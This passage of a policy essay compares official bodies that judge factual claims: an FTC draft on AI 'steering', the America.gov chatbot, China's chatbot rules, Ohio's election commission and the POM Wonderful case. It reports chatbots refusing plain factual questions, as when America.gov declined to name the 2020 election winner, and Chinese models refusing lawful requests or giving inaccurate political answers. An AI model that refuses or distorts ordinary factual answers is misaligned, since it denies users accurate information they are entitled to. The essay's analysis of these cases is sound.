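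The draft contains little about evidence. Arnold & Porter expect companies to complain that it does not clearly define "accuracy", "objectivity", "ideological objectives" or "best output". The draft sets no threshold for how inaccurate an answer must be, and no method for separating a system's claims or deciding how a reasonable listener would understand them. The procedure that Evans and colleagues proposed would let critics see which judgement had decided a ruling, but the draft would make this difficult.

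The proposal provides more accountability than the comments sometimes suggest. A policy statement lacks the force of law, as Public Knowledge and its allies stress, and judges now decide for themselves what Section 5 means. If the FTC accused a company of hidden steering, the company could argue its case, see the reasons for any ruling and appeal to a court, so a captured Commission could not simply declare an answer about systemic racism illegal and have it removed.

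But it might not need to. Suppose a developer's lawyers are 90% sure of winning a case, but fighting it would cost $5 million. No single answer about systemic racism earns a company anything like that much, so the cheapest course is to train the model to avoid the subject. If the developer does that, the courts have no case to review. The three groups call this sort of pressure "jawboning" and argue that vague standards make it easier.

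The Commission's independence is also in doubt. Congress gave it five seats and allowed no party more than three, so that members from the other party could at least object in public. Trump dismissed the two Democratic members in March 2025, and the Commission voted 2–0 to publish the draft. In the announcement (FTC, 2026), Chairman Andrew Ferguson said that comments would help produce a final policy that "advances President Donald Trump's goal" of American dominance in AI. An administration that had already listed the ideas it disliked would therefore have a lot of influence over how the Commission judged chatbots, though this doesn't prove that the Commission would judge them unfairly.

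Overriding state laws would give AI companies more freedom in the short run, because a developer would no longer risk punishment from both Colorado and the FTC. It would also leave one national body with no other regulator to contradict it.

This history is better evidence for one part of the Ministry of Truth argument, that politicians will want the power to judge AI accuracy and will describe what they want as a defence of truth. It gives less support to the argument's prediction that a body set up to correct plain errors will drift into contested opinion, because the Commission's draft began as an answer to a president's complaint about ideology. Federal action did widen somewhat in scope, going in less than a year from an order about the government's own purchases to a proposal about everyone's chatbots.

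At the end of August 2026, the Federal Register still listed the draft as a proposal with no effective date. Colorado's revised rules begin to apply on January 1, 2027, according to PPC Land's *FTC move could force Colorado to rewrite new AI bias law* (2026). A company facing conflicting demands from Colorado and the Commission might test the Commission's theory in court. The draft leaves open whether the Commission would act only against hidden instructions or would also dispute accounts of history.

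### The America.gov chatbot

On September 29, 2026, Trump launched America.gov, a website with a chatbot that helps people find government services and information. It runs on Google's Gemini and on Grok. Reporters soon noticed that the chatbot's answers contradicted the president.

Associated Press journalists asked the America.gov chatbot about several of Trump's favourite subjects. *Trump's new AI website America.gov said Biden won 2020* (Weissert, 2026) reports that the chatbot said official sources did not show that widespread fraud had changed the result of the 2020 election. The chatbot also attributed recent global warming largely to human emissions and said the Constitution bars anyone from being elected president more than twice. Adam Schiff, a Democratic senator, shared a screenshot and welcomed "a straight answer from someone in the Trump administration".

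Some of the answers changed while Trump was still speaking at the launch. When the journalists asked about the election again, the chatbot replied that it couldn't answer "political questions". It gave the same reply when they asked whether Trump had been impeached or convicted of felonies, both matters of record.

The chatbot's answers were inconsistent the next day. In *Ask Trump's AI chatbot who won in 2020*, Lotz (2026) reports that it refused to answer that question when she asked at about 9:15 in the morning. It also refused her questions about the Capitol riot and Barack Obama's birthplace. An editor in New Jersey got refusals too, but the chatbot told a colleague in Arkansas that Joe Biden had won. By the time Lotz's article appeared later that day, it was answering her questions again. Meanwhile, it continued to contradict Trump about the economy. According to *US government’s new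 AI chatbot pulls back from debunking Trump* (2026), an agency report in The Straits Times, the chatbot was asked whether inflation under Biden had been the worst ever and replied that official figures did not support this.

Nobody outside the government has established why this happened. The headline on Weissert's article blames the White House, but the article itself does not show who or what changed the answers. The White House said only that it would keep updating the site to provide accurate and reliable information. The General Services Administration did not immediately reply when Lotz asked about the chatbot's restrictions.

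There are innocent explanations. David Nesting, a former federal technology official, told Lotz that a question about an election may fall near the limit of what a model treats as too political, so the model sometimes answers and sometimes refuses. The site might also have sent some questions to Gemini and others to Grok, or reused stored answers, which it can keep for up to two hours. Rumman Chowdhury, who directs a foundation that evaluates AI, agreed that chance could be responsible but added that the restrictions might be aligning answers with what the president or his party wants.

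Chance and stored answers explain quite well why two colleagues got different replies on the same morning, but less well why the refusals seem to have begun partway through the launch, after several news organisations had received direct answers. New instructions would explain that timing, but then someone must have relaxed them by the next afternoon, at least for some users. An outsider could probably have told a change of instructions from chance by asking the site the same ten questions a hundred times an hour, starting at the launch.

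Even if someone in the White House ordered the refusals, the episode would not show what the government would do with power over other people's AI. A government can decide what its own website discusses, just as it decides what goes into its leaflets. Anyone who got a refusal from America.gov could ask another chatbot, and Schiff remained free to publish his screenshot. Also, as far as these reports show, the chatbot declined to answer but never claimed that Trump had won, whereas Winston Smith's job at the Ministry of Truth was to falsify records.

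The comparison with the FTC's proposal is still awkward for the administration. Spencer Fane's summary of the draft lists silently avoiding politically sensitive topics as one example of steering. If a private company's chatbot began telling users that it did not discuss election results, the company could say that this notice was its disclosure. The Commission might then ask who had told the company to stop discussing them, and whether users expected a factual question to count as politics.

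America.gov treated a question about who won an election as "political commentary" and a question about inflation records as factual, although the government keeps official records of both. An evaluator applying the caveat rule would have to make the same kind of distinction, and would be similarly tempted to count a fact as controversial because a powerful person disputes it.

The administration plans a version for early 2027 that will let people complete applications and renewals through the site, including enrolling in Medicare, the public health insurance programme for older Americans. People will have more reason to rely on the government's chatbot when they need to know whether they qualify for Medicare than when they want to know who won the 2020 election, which they can look up elsewhere.

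## Whether official judges of fact have kept to facts

The FTC's AI proposal is too new to show whether officials who start by judging facts end up judging opinions, but some other institutions have longer records. Chinese regulators have vetted chatbots since 2023. An Ohio commission ruled on false campaign statements until a federal court stopped it in 2014, and the FTC has required advertisers to have evidence for their factual claims since at least 1972. The Ministry of Truth objection is that power over facts will spread to opinions, so what each body was first required to judge matters as well as what it judged later.

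### China's test for chatbots

In the summer of 2023 the Chinese government issued its Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services. Article 4 requires generative AI to uphold "core socialist values" and bans content that incites people to overturn the socialist system, harms the nation's image or undermines national unity. Article 17 requires any service that could shape public opinion or mobilise people to complete a security assessment and register its algorithm with the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator, before it opens to the public. CEIAS, a Central European institute that studies Asia, counts 611 services registered by November 2025.

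Most of these duties have nothing to do with truth. An accurate account of the 1989 Tiananmen massacre could easily count as harming the nation's image.

A national standard describes how to test a model, the Standardization Administration of China's *Cybersecurity Technology* (2025), also known as GB/T 45654-2025. It took effect on November 1, 2025, and builds on a technical document from the national cybersecurity standards committee, TC260's *Basic security requirements for generative artificial intelligence service* (2024), or TC260-003. The new standard lists 31 risks and sets these thresholds:

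| Question bank | Minimum size | Minimum sample | Required result |
|---|---|---|---|
| General questions | 2,000 | 1,000 | At least 90% of answers free of all 31 risks |
| Questions the model should refuse | 500 | 300 | At least 95% refused |
| Questions the model should answer | 500 | 300 | At most 5% refused |

Falsehood is a small part of this scheme. "False and harmful information" is one of eight violations of socialist core values, alongside subversion and separatism. Gross inaccuracy is a separate risk, but only for sensitive services such as medical or financial advice. The general question bank needs at least 50 questions on false and harmful information and 20 on gross inaccuracy, together 3.5% of the minimum total, though a developer may add more. The standard also tells developers to bring their models' answers closer to "common scientific knowledge and mainstream perception",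 which could include mistakes that most people share.

One reply based on narrow scope was that an evaluator can forbid an AI system to make a claim but can rarely order it to make one. The Chinese standard comes close to giving such an order. The questions that a model should answer must cover China's political system, history and "heroic martyrs", so a developer can't pass by training its model to avoid these topics, and the model's answers must not harm the national image. The standard does not dictate the wording, but it rules out much of what a critic would want to say.

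The rules also apply to training data. Developers may not collect data from a source if more than 5% of a sample contains "illegal and unhealthy" information, which includes all the political violations. Evans and colleagues warned that a captured certifier could demand "brainwashed" systems, and it would do so with roughly this kind of rule.

### What Chinese models refuse to say

In *Political censorship in large language models originating from China* (2026), Pan and Xu asked four Chinese models and five American ones 145 questions about Chinese politics. They took their topics from events censored on social media, Human Rights Watch reports, and Chinese-language Wikipedia pages that the government had individually blocked. They generally asked each model every question in 100 separate conversations.

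When asked questions in Chinese, BaiChuan refused to answer about 60% of the time, DeepSeek 36%, Ernie Bot 32% and ChatGLM 10%. No American model refused more than 2.8% of the time.

Pan and Xu also counted completely inaccurate answers, meaning those that left out the key facts. DeepSeek's rate was about 22%, compared with 6% to 10% for the American models they scored. One Chinese model described Liu Xiaobo, the imprisoned Nobel Peace Prize winner, as a Japanese scientist known for his work on nuclear weapons technology. But the rate for BaiChuan and ChatGLM was only about 8%, within the American range. The Chinese and American models therefore differ much more clearly in refusals than in accuracy.

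Pan and Xu asked the same questions in English to test whether Chinese models refuse more because they were trained on Chinese text, which is missing some subjects after decades of censorship. All the models refused somewhat less often in English, but the gap between Chinese and American models remained much larger than the gap between languages. Greater caution or lower ability in general can't fully explain the gap between the models either, because it shrank on 30 less sensitive questions.

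This suggests that companies restrict their models on purpose, but it doesn't prove that the 2023 rules made them do it. Pan and Xu say their study can't establish causation. ChatGLM, which refused least, was the only Chinese model whose version dated from before the Measures took effect, but its academic origins may also explain its openness. Three of the four Chinese models date from 2023, before either version of the testing standard existed, so the thresholds can't explain their behaviour.

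Refusals are also an imperfect sign of censorship. *What Large Language Models Do Not Talk About* (2025) counted refusals to answer questions about political figures and found that some models had responded that they did not know who the person was.

Two findings suggest that the restrictions go further than the government needs. When Pan and Xu asked DeepSeek for travel advice about a section of the Great Wall, it refused, possibly because rock inscriptions nearby praise Mao Zedong. *What a Model Refuses, a State Fears* (2026) compared requests that could help people organise with requests that only express a political view. Chinese models refused the first kind far more often, even when the activity was lawful, peaceful and supportive of the government, but they also refused 42% of anti-government requests that had little potential to mobilise anyone.

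When three of the models were asked in a separate task to classify the requests, they correctly labelled 95% of the political criticism as non-mobilising. In 2013, King, Pan and Roberts found that censors of Chinese social media allowed criticism of the government but silenced calls for collective action. If that was still the policy, the models are stricter than the human censors were. The most likely reason, which critics of truthfulness standards give, is that a developer risks more by answering than by refusing.

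Some of this bias may be spreading abroad through training data. *An Analysis of Chinese Censorship Bias in LLMs* reports signs of it in every model tested. Fortune (2026) describes research suggesting that China's control of information also affects AI built elsewhere, though without evidence that Beijing manipulated the companies that built it. This somewhat supports the argument that an official view can become entrenched as later models learn from text that earlier rulings shaped.

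China censored newspapers, websites and social media long before it regulated chatbots, and Pan and Xu describe the AI rules as an extension of that system. The Chinese case therefore shows how an existing censor uses a testing standard, but it isn't evidence that such a standard leads to censorship. It should still worry anyone who thinks a future government might inherit the standard, because whoever writes the questions can use the same thresholds and question banks to censor.

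### Ohio's judges of campaign lies

Ohio is a better test of the objection because its officials worked in a democracy with free newspapers and independent courts. State law made it a crime to spread a false statement about a candidate during a campaign in order to help elect or defeat that candidate. The speaker had to know the statement was false or be reckless about whether it was. A similar provision covered ballot issues. Anyone could complain to the Ohio Elections Commission, whose members the state chose partly by political party.

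In 2010 Steven Driehaus, a Democratic congressman, complained about the Susan B. Anthony List, an anti-abortion group. In a press release, the group had accused him of voting for "taxpayer-funded abortion" because he had voted for the Affordable Care Act, President Obama's health insurance law. According to the Sixth Circuit Appellate Blog, Driehaus had criticised the bill for failing to stop federal money from funding abortions, and had said he would not vote for it unless Congress added a ban. He then voted for it without one.

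Whether Driehaus had voted for taxpayer-funded abortion depends on how strictly you read the phrase. A strict reader would say he voted for a health law, while a loose reader would say he voted to let the money be spent. The dispute is like the one about "no guns whatsoever" at the Capitol, and a panel of the commission had to settle it in the middle of an election campaign. According to the Toledo Blade, the panel voted 2–1 that there was probable cause to think the statement false. Driehaus lost the election and withdrew his complaint, so the full commission never ruled.

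The group had also planned a billboard, which never went up. A second organisation, which opposes higher taxes and public spending, wanted to make similar accusations in a mass email and joined the court challenge. According to *Ohio's Truth Ministry vs. Cato's Truthiness Brief*, a critical account of the case, the law prevented both groups from targeting Driehaus as they wished. The complaint therefore helped to keep a contested claim from voters even though no one had found it false.

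#### How the commission was used

The best figures on the commission come from a brief by Ohio's attorney general, Mike DeWine (Ohio Attorney General, 2014). He was responsible for defending the law, and lawyers in his office did so, but he filed this separate brief to tell the Supreme Court that the law might chill protected speech. The brief cites an earlier review of the commission's files on complaints about candidates from 2001 to 2010. The commission found no probable cause in 260 cases, dismissed 48 after a hearing and found violations in 90. In another 112, the complainant withdrew or gave up.

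About 18% of the 510 complaints led to a finding against the speaker. A commission that wanted to silence people would probably have found more violations. The ABA Journal's *The Mud Is Flung Despite State Laws Barring Political Lies* cites a newspaper's finding that the commission had not referred any cases to prosecutors in a decade, although the law allowed up to six months in jail.

The damage came earlier in the process. When someone complained shortly before an election, a panel had to hold a public hearing within days, and the commission had to tell the press. The panel could decide without hearing from the accused, and it needed only "probable cause", a much weaker standard than the "clear and convincing evidence" required for a final ruling. But a candidate could advertise the panel's finding immediately, and many voters would take it to mean that the state had caught an opponent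 lying. Of 21 complaints about ballot issues in 2010 and 2011, 16 seem to have reached a panel in the last week before the vote.

DeWine thought that many complainants intended only this and dropped the matter once the election was over. The 112 abandoned complaints fit his explanation, but the complainants may also have just lost interest by then. More than four-fifths of the complaints ended without a finding of a violation, and the law provided no way to screen out frivolous ones before a hearing.

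Some appeals succeeded, but too late to affect the elections. In one case the commission ruled against a trade union by 4–3 on the day before the election. About a year and a half later, an appeal court reversed the ruling because the union's statement was ambiguous and the union's reading of it was reasonable. Other reversals took from nearly two years to almost three. DeWine chose these cases to support his argument, and few people appealed, so the cases can't show how often the commission was wrong.

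#### What the judges said

In 2014 the Supreme Court allowed the two groups to challenge the law even though Driehaus had dropped his complaint. A district judge then struck it down, and a federal appeals court upheld that decision in *Susan B. Anthony List, et al. v. Driehaus, et al* (Cole, 2016). Writing for the appeals court, Cole accepted that Ohio had a compelling interest in fair elections but thought the law served that interest badly. Besides the timing and the lack of screening, he objected that the law covered trivial falsehoods, so a lie about a candidate's shoe size was as punishable as a lie about an important vote. He also objected that it could be used against a billboard company that had only put up someone else's message.

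Cole relied on the opinions in *Alvarez*, the case about a false claim to a medal, when he considered whether officials should decide political truth at all. He quoted Kennedy's warning about a power with no clear limit, and Justice Stephen Breyer's statement that the pervasiveness of false statements "provides a weapon to a government broadly empowered to prosecute falsity". Breyer added that unpopular people might fear that the government would use that weapon selectively.

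Most of Cole's objections are to procedures, which a legislature could improve. Cole thought an earlier version of the Ohio law avoided some of these problems, because it had no preliminary findings and the commission announced nothing until it had finished investigating. But the trouble did not come only from Ohio's rules. Another federal appeals court, striking down a similar law in Minnesota, wrote that "no amount of narrow tailoring" could save it. Courts in Massachusetts and Washington State also rejected such laws, and Washington's highest court found that candidates had manipulated that state's law.

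Critics at the time called the commission a Ministry of Truth. *Ohio Election Commission v. Susan B. Anthony List*, a law firm's announcement of its brief in the case, uses that phrase, and the ACLU of Ohio also opposed the law. The comparison is only partly right. As the objection predicts, the commission ruled on contested claims and partisans exploited it. But they did not need to control it, because they could get what they wanted by filing complaints with honest officials. Its mistakes also did not become a lasting official view, because courts overturned some of them and the public moved on to the next election.

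Nor did the commission drift from plain facts into politics. The legislature gave it political speech to judge from the beginning.

For AI, this lesson applies mostly to adjudicators that wait for complaints. If a company could accuse a rival's chatbot of negligent falsehood just before a product launch and get a public preliminary finding within three days, it would have much the same incentive to abuse the process as an Ohio candidate. An adjudicator could reduce that incentive by keeping early findings confidential and charging for frivolous complaints. Checking a random sample of answers would help more, because nobody could choose the target.

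Ohio lost the cases on both the candidate and ballot-issue provisions of its false-statement law. In July 2016 a federal court ordered the state to pay its opponents' legal fees, according to the Ohio Legislative Service Commission's *Catalog of Budget Line Items* (2016). The Ohio Elections Commission's remaining cases passed to a new body in January 2026. The new body's list of offences, published in *Ohio Election Integrity Commission*, covers matters such as campaign finance and illegal voting but does not mention false statements.

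### Evidence for a glass of juice

The FTC's work on advertising is the most encouraging of the three cases. Under its usual test for deception, the agency first decides what claim an advertisement conveys, and it can treat an unsupported claim as deceptive even if nobody shows it to be false. An advertiser needs a "reasonable basis" for saying that a product works. The evidence required depends partly on how easy it is to get, what experts in the field would expect, and how much harm a false claim would do. If the advertiser says or implies that science has proved the claim, it needs enough evidence to satisfy the relevant scientists.

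An advertiser without good evidence for a statement can therefore break the rule even if the statement later turns out to be true. Evans and colleagues' proposed standard has the same feature, but the FTC's is stricter in one way, because the advertiser must already have the evidence when making the statement.

The leading case concerns POM Wonderful, a pomegranate juice company that spent more than $35 million on research and advertised that its products could treat or prevent heart disease, prostate cancer and erectile dysfunction. In one study, ten patients drank the juice for a year, and the wall of an artery in the neck became up to 30% thinner. Two later studies, with 73 and 289 patients, found no significant difference between the juice and a placebo. POM knew about both by 2006, but in 2008 and 2009 it spent $1 million on advertisements that repeated the 30% figure and left out the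 later results.

The FTC brought a case against POM Wonderful in 2010 over 43 advertisements and other promotional items. After a trial, an administrative judge found 19 of them deceptive. Both sides appealed to the commissioners, who found 36 deceptive. POM then went to a federal appeals court, which upheld the finding of deception in *POM Wonderful LLC, et al v. FTC* (Srinivasan, 2015). The court also agreed that POM needed at least one randomised controlled trial, which assigns people by chance to the product or a comparison, before claiming that its products treat or prevent a disease.

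The judge and the commissioners disagreed about 17 of the 43 items, or 40%, although they had the same evidence and applied the same test. One item that both condemned showed a drip running through a bottle of juice under the words "Life support". They took it to mean that the juice helps prevent heart disease, which is a fair reading but not the only one. Even in a narrow commercial field, officials have a lot of discretion in deciding what a sentence or a picture means. That discretion does less harm here than in Ohio, because the worst result is that a company has to make more modest claims about its juice.

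#### What critics call overreach

The main complaint is that the FTC demands too much evidence. The commissioners had required POM to have two randomised trials before making any claim about any disease. POM protested that trials are expensive and that it is "difficult, if not impossible, to 'blind' a fruit", meaning to keep people from knowing whether they are getting the real thing. The court was not persuaded, since POM also sold pills and had already run blinded trials of its juice.

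But the court struck down the regulator's requirement for a second trial in every case. Srinivasan imagined one large, excellent trial that convinces every expert that a supplement prevents a disease. Under the order, the company could have told customers about the result only if it added that the evidence was inconclusive, which would have been false. A badly designed caveat rule risks requiring false statements like this one.

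The Washington Legal Foundation (2015), a free-market legal group, thought the ruling undercut the FTC's broader position that food and supplement makers need such trials for most health claims. It expected courts to be especially reluctant to require trials for general claims about nutrition. Public Citizen, a consumer group that supported the agency in court, replied that the FTC's approach protects customers from falsehoods while letting companies rely on science that is still developing. The court's compromise seems about right, because a rule that keeps true information about a disease from patients can do as much harm as a false advertisement.

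The court reviewed the FTC's findings less closely than the word "appeal" may suggest. By law, a court must accept the FTC's findings of fact if substantial evidence supports them, even if the judges would have weighed that evidence differently. The commissioners also decide whether to bring a case and then hear the agency's internal appeal. Few companies get as far as POM did. Crowell & Moring's *The D.C. Circuit's POM Wonderful Decision* (2015), a law firm's note to clients, reports that the FTC called the POM decision the first litigated one on its analysis of health claims for ordinary foods. Many other companies settled, often accepting orders that set out no reasoning for a court to review.

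The agency's demands grew stricter over time. It asked for better trials, but it didn't start ruling on new kinds of subject, such as whether a company's view of farm subsidies was correct. More than fifty years passed before it suggested using the same law on accounts of history, in a 2026 proposal on AI that followed a president's order.

### What separates the cases

| | China's AI rules | Ohio's campaign law | The FTC's advertising rules |
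|---|---|---|---|
| Subject matter | Whatever a chatbot tells the public, above all about politics | Candidates and ballot issues | Products for sale |
| Burden of proof | The developer must pass tests before release | Probable cause for a first public finding, clear and convincing evidence for a violation | The advertiser must have evidence, and the FTC must show that it falls short |
| Independence | None from the government | Members chosen partly by party | Two parties represented until 2025 |
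| Appeal | To courts under Communist Party leadership | To state courts, usually long after the election | To the commissioners, then to a federal court that defers on facts |
| Who can start a case | The regulator, with channels for public complaints | Anyone, including a rival | Only the FTC |

The burden of proof explains little of the difference in effect between Ohio's system and the FTC's. Ohio's formal rules protected speakers better. A final ruling there required clear and convincing evidence that the speaker had lied or been reckless, while an advertiser can break the law with a claim it sincerely believes. Yet Ohio's system did more to disrupt political argument, because the accusation, rather than the final ruling, harmed speakers.

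Subject matter and control over complaints look more important. A randomised trial can show whether juice protects arteries, and both sides will usually agree on what counts as a good trial, but no trial can show whether a vote for a health law was a vote for taxpayer-funded abortion. A juice company's rivals would also like the FTC to denounce it, but they can't force the agency to hold a hearing.

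We can't tell from these cases how much each feature matters, because the cases differ in all five at once. The FTC may have kept to products because its officials were restrained, or because American courts protect political speech far more strongly than advertising and would have stopped it from going further. If the courts were the main reason, a country with weaker courts could copy the FTC's rules and get a worse result.

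China's regulators and Ohio's commission had political speech in their remit from the start, and the one body that started with products stayed with them for half a century. None of the three moved gradually from judging plain facts to policing opinion, as the objection predicts. This suggests that the founding law matters more than the objection allows. General-purpose chatbots are therefore a hard case, because the same system may answer questions about sunscreen and abortion funding in one conversation, and a law that covers all its answers gives the evaluator authority over both subjects from the start.

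Three cases are too few to show how often such bodies fail. Even in a random sample, one failure in three would give a 95% confidence interval of about 1% to 91% for the failure rate. These three were also not chosen at random. People write about Ohio because its law reached the Supreme Court, while neither side notices an agency that quietly checks paint labels. To estimate a rate, a researcher could list every public body that rules on factual claims in, say, thirty democracies, including those that oversee drug labels and company accounts. The researcher could then draw a sample before looking at the rulings and count how many bodies had begun to judge opinions within twenty years.
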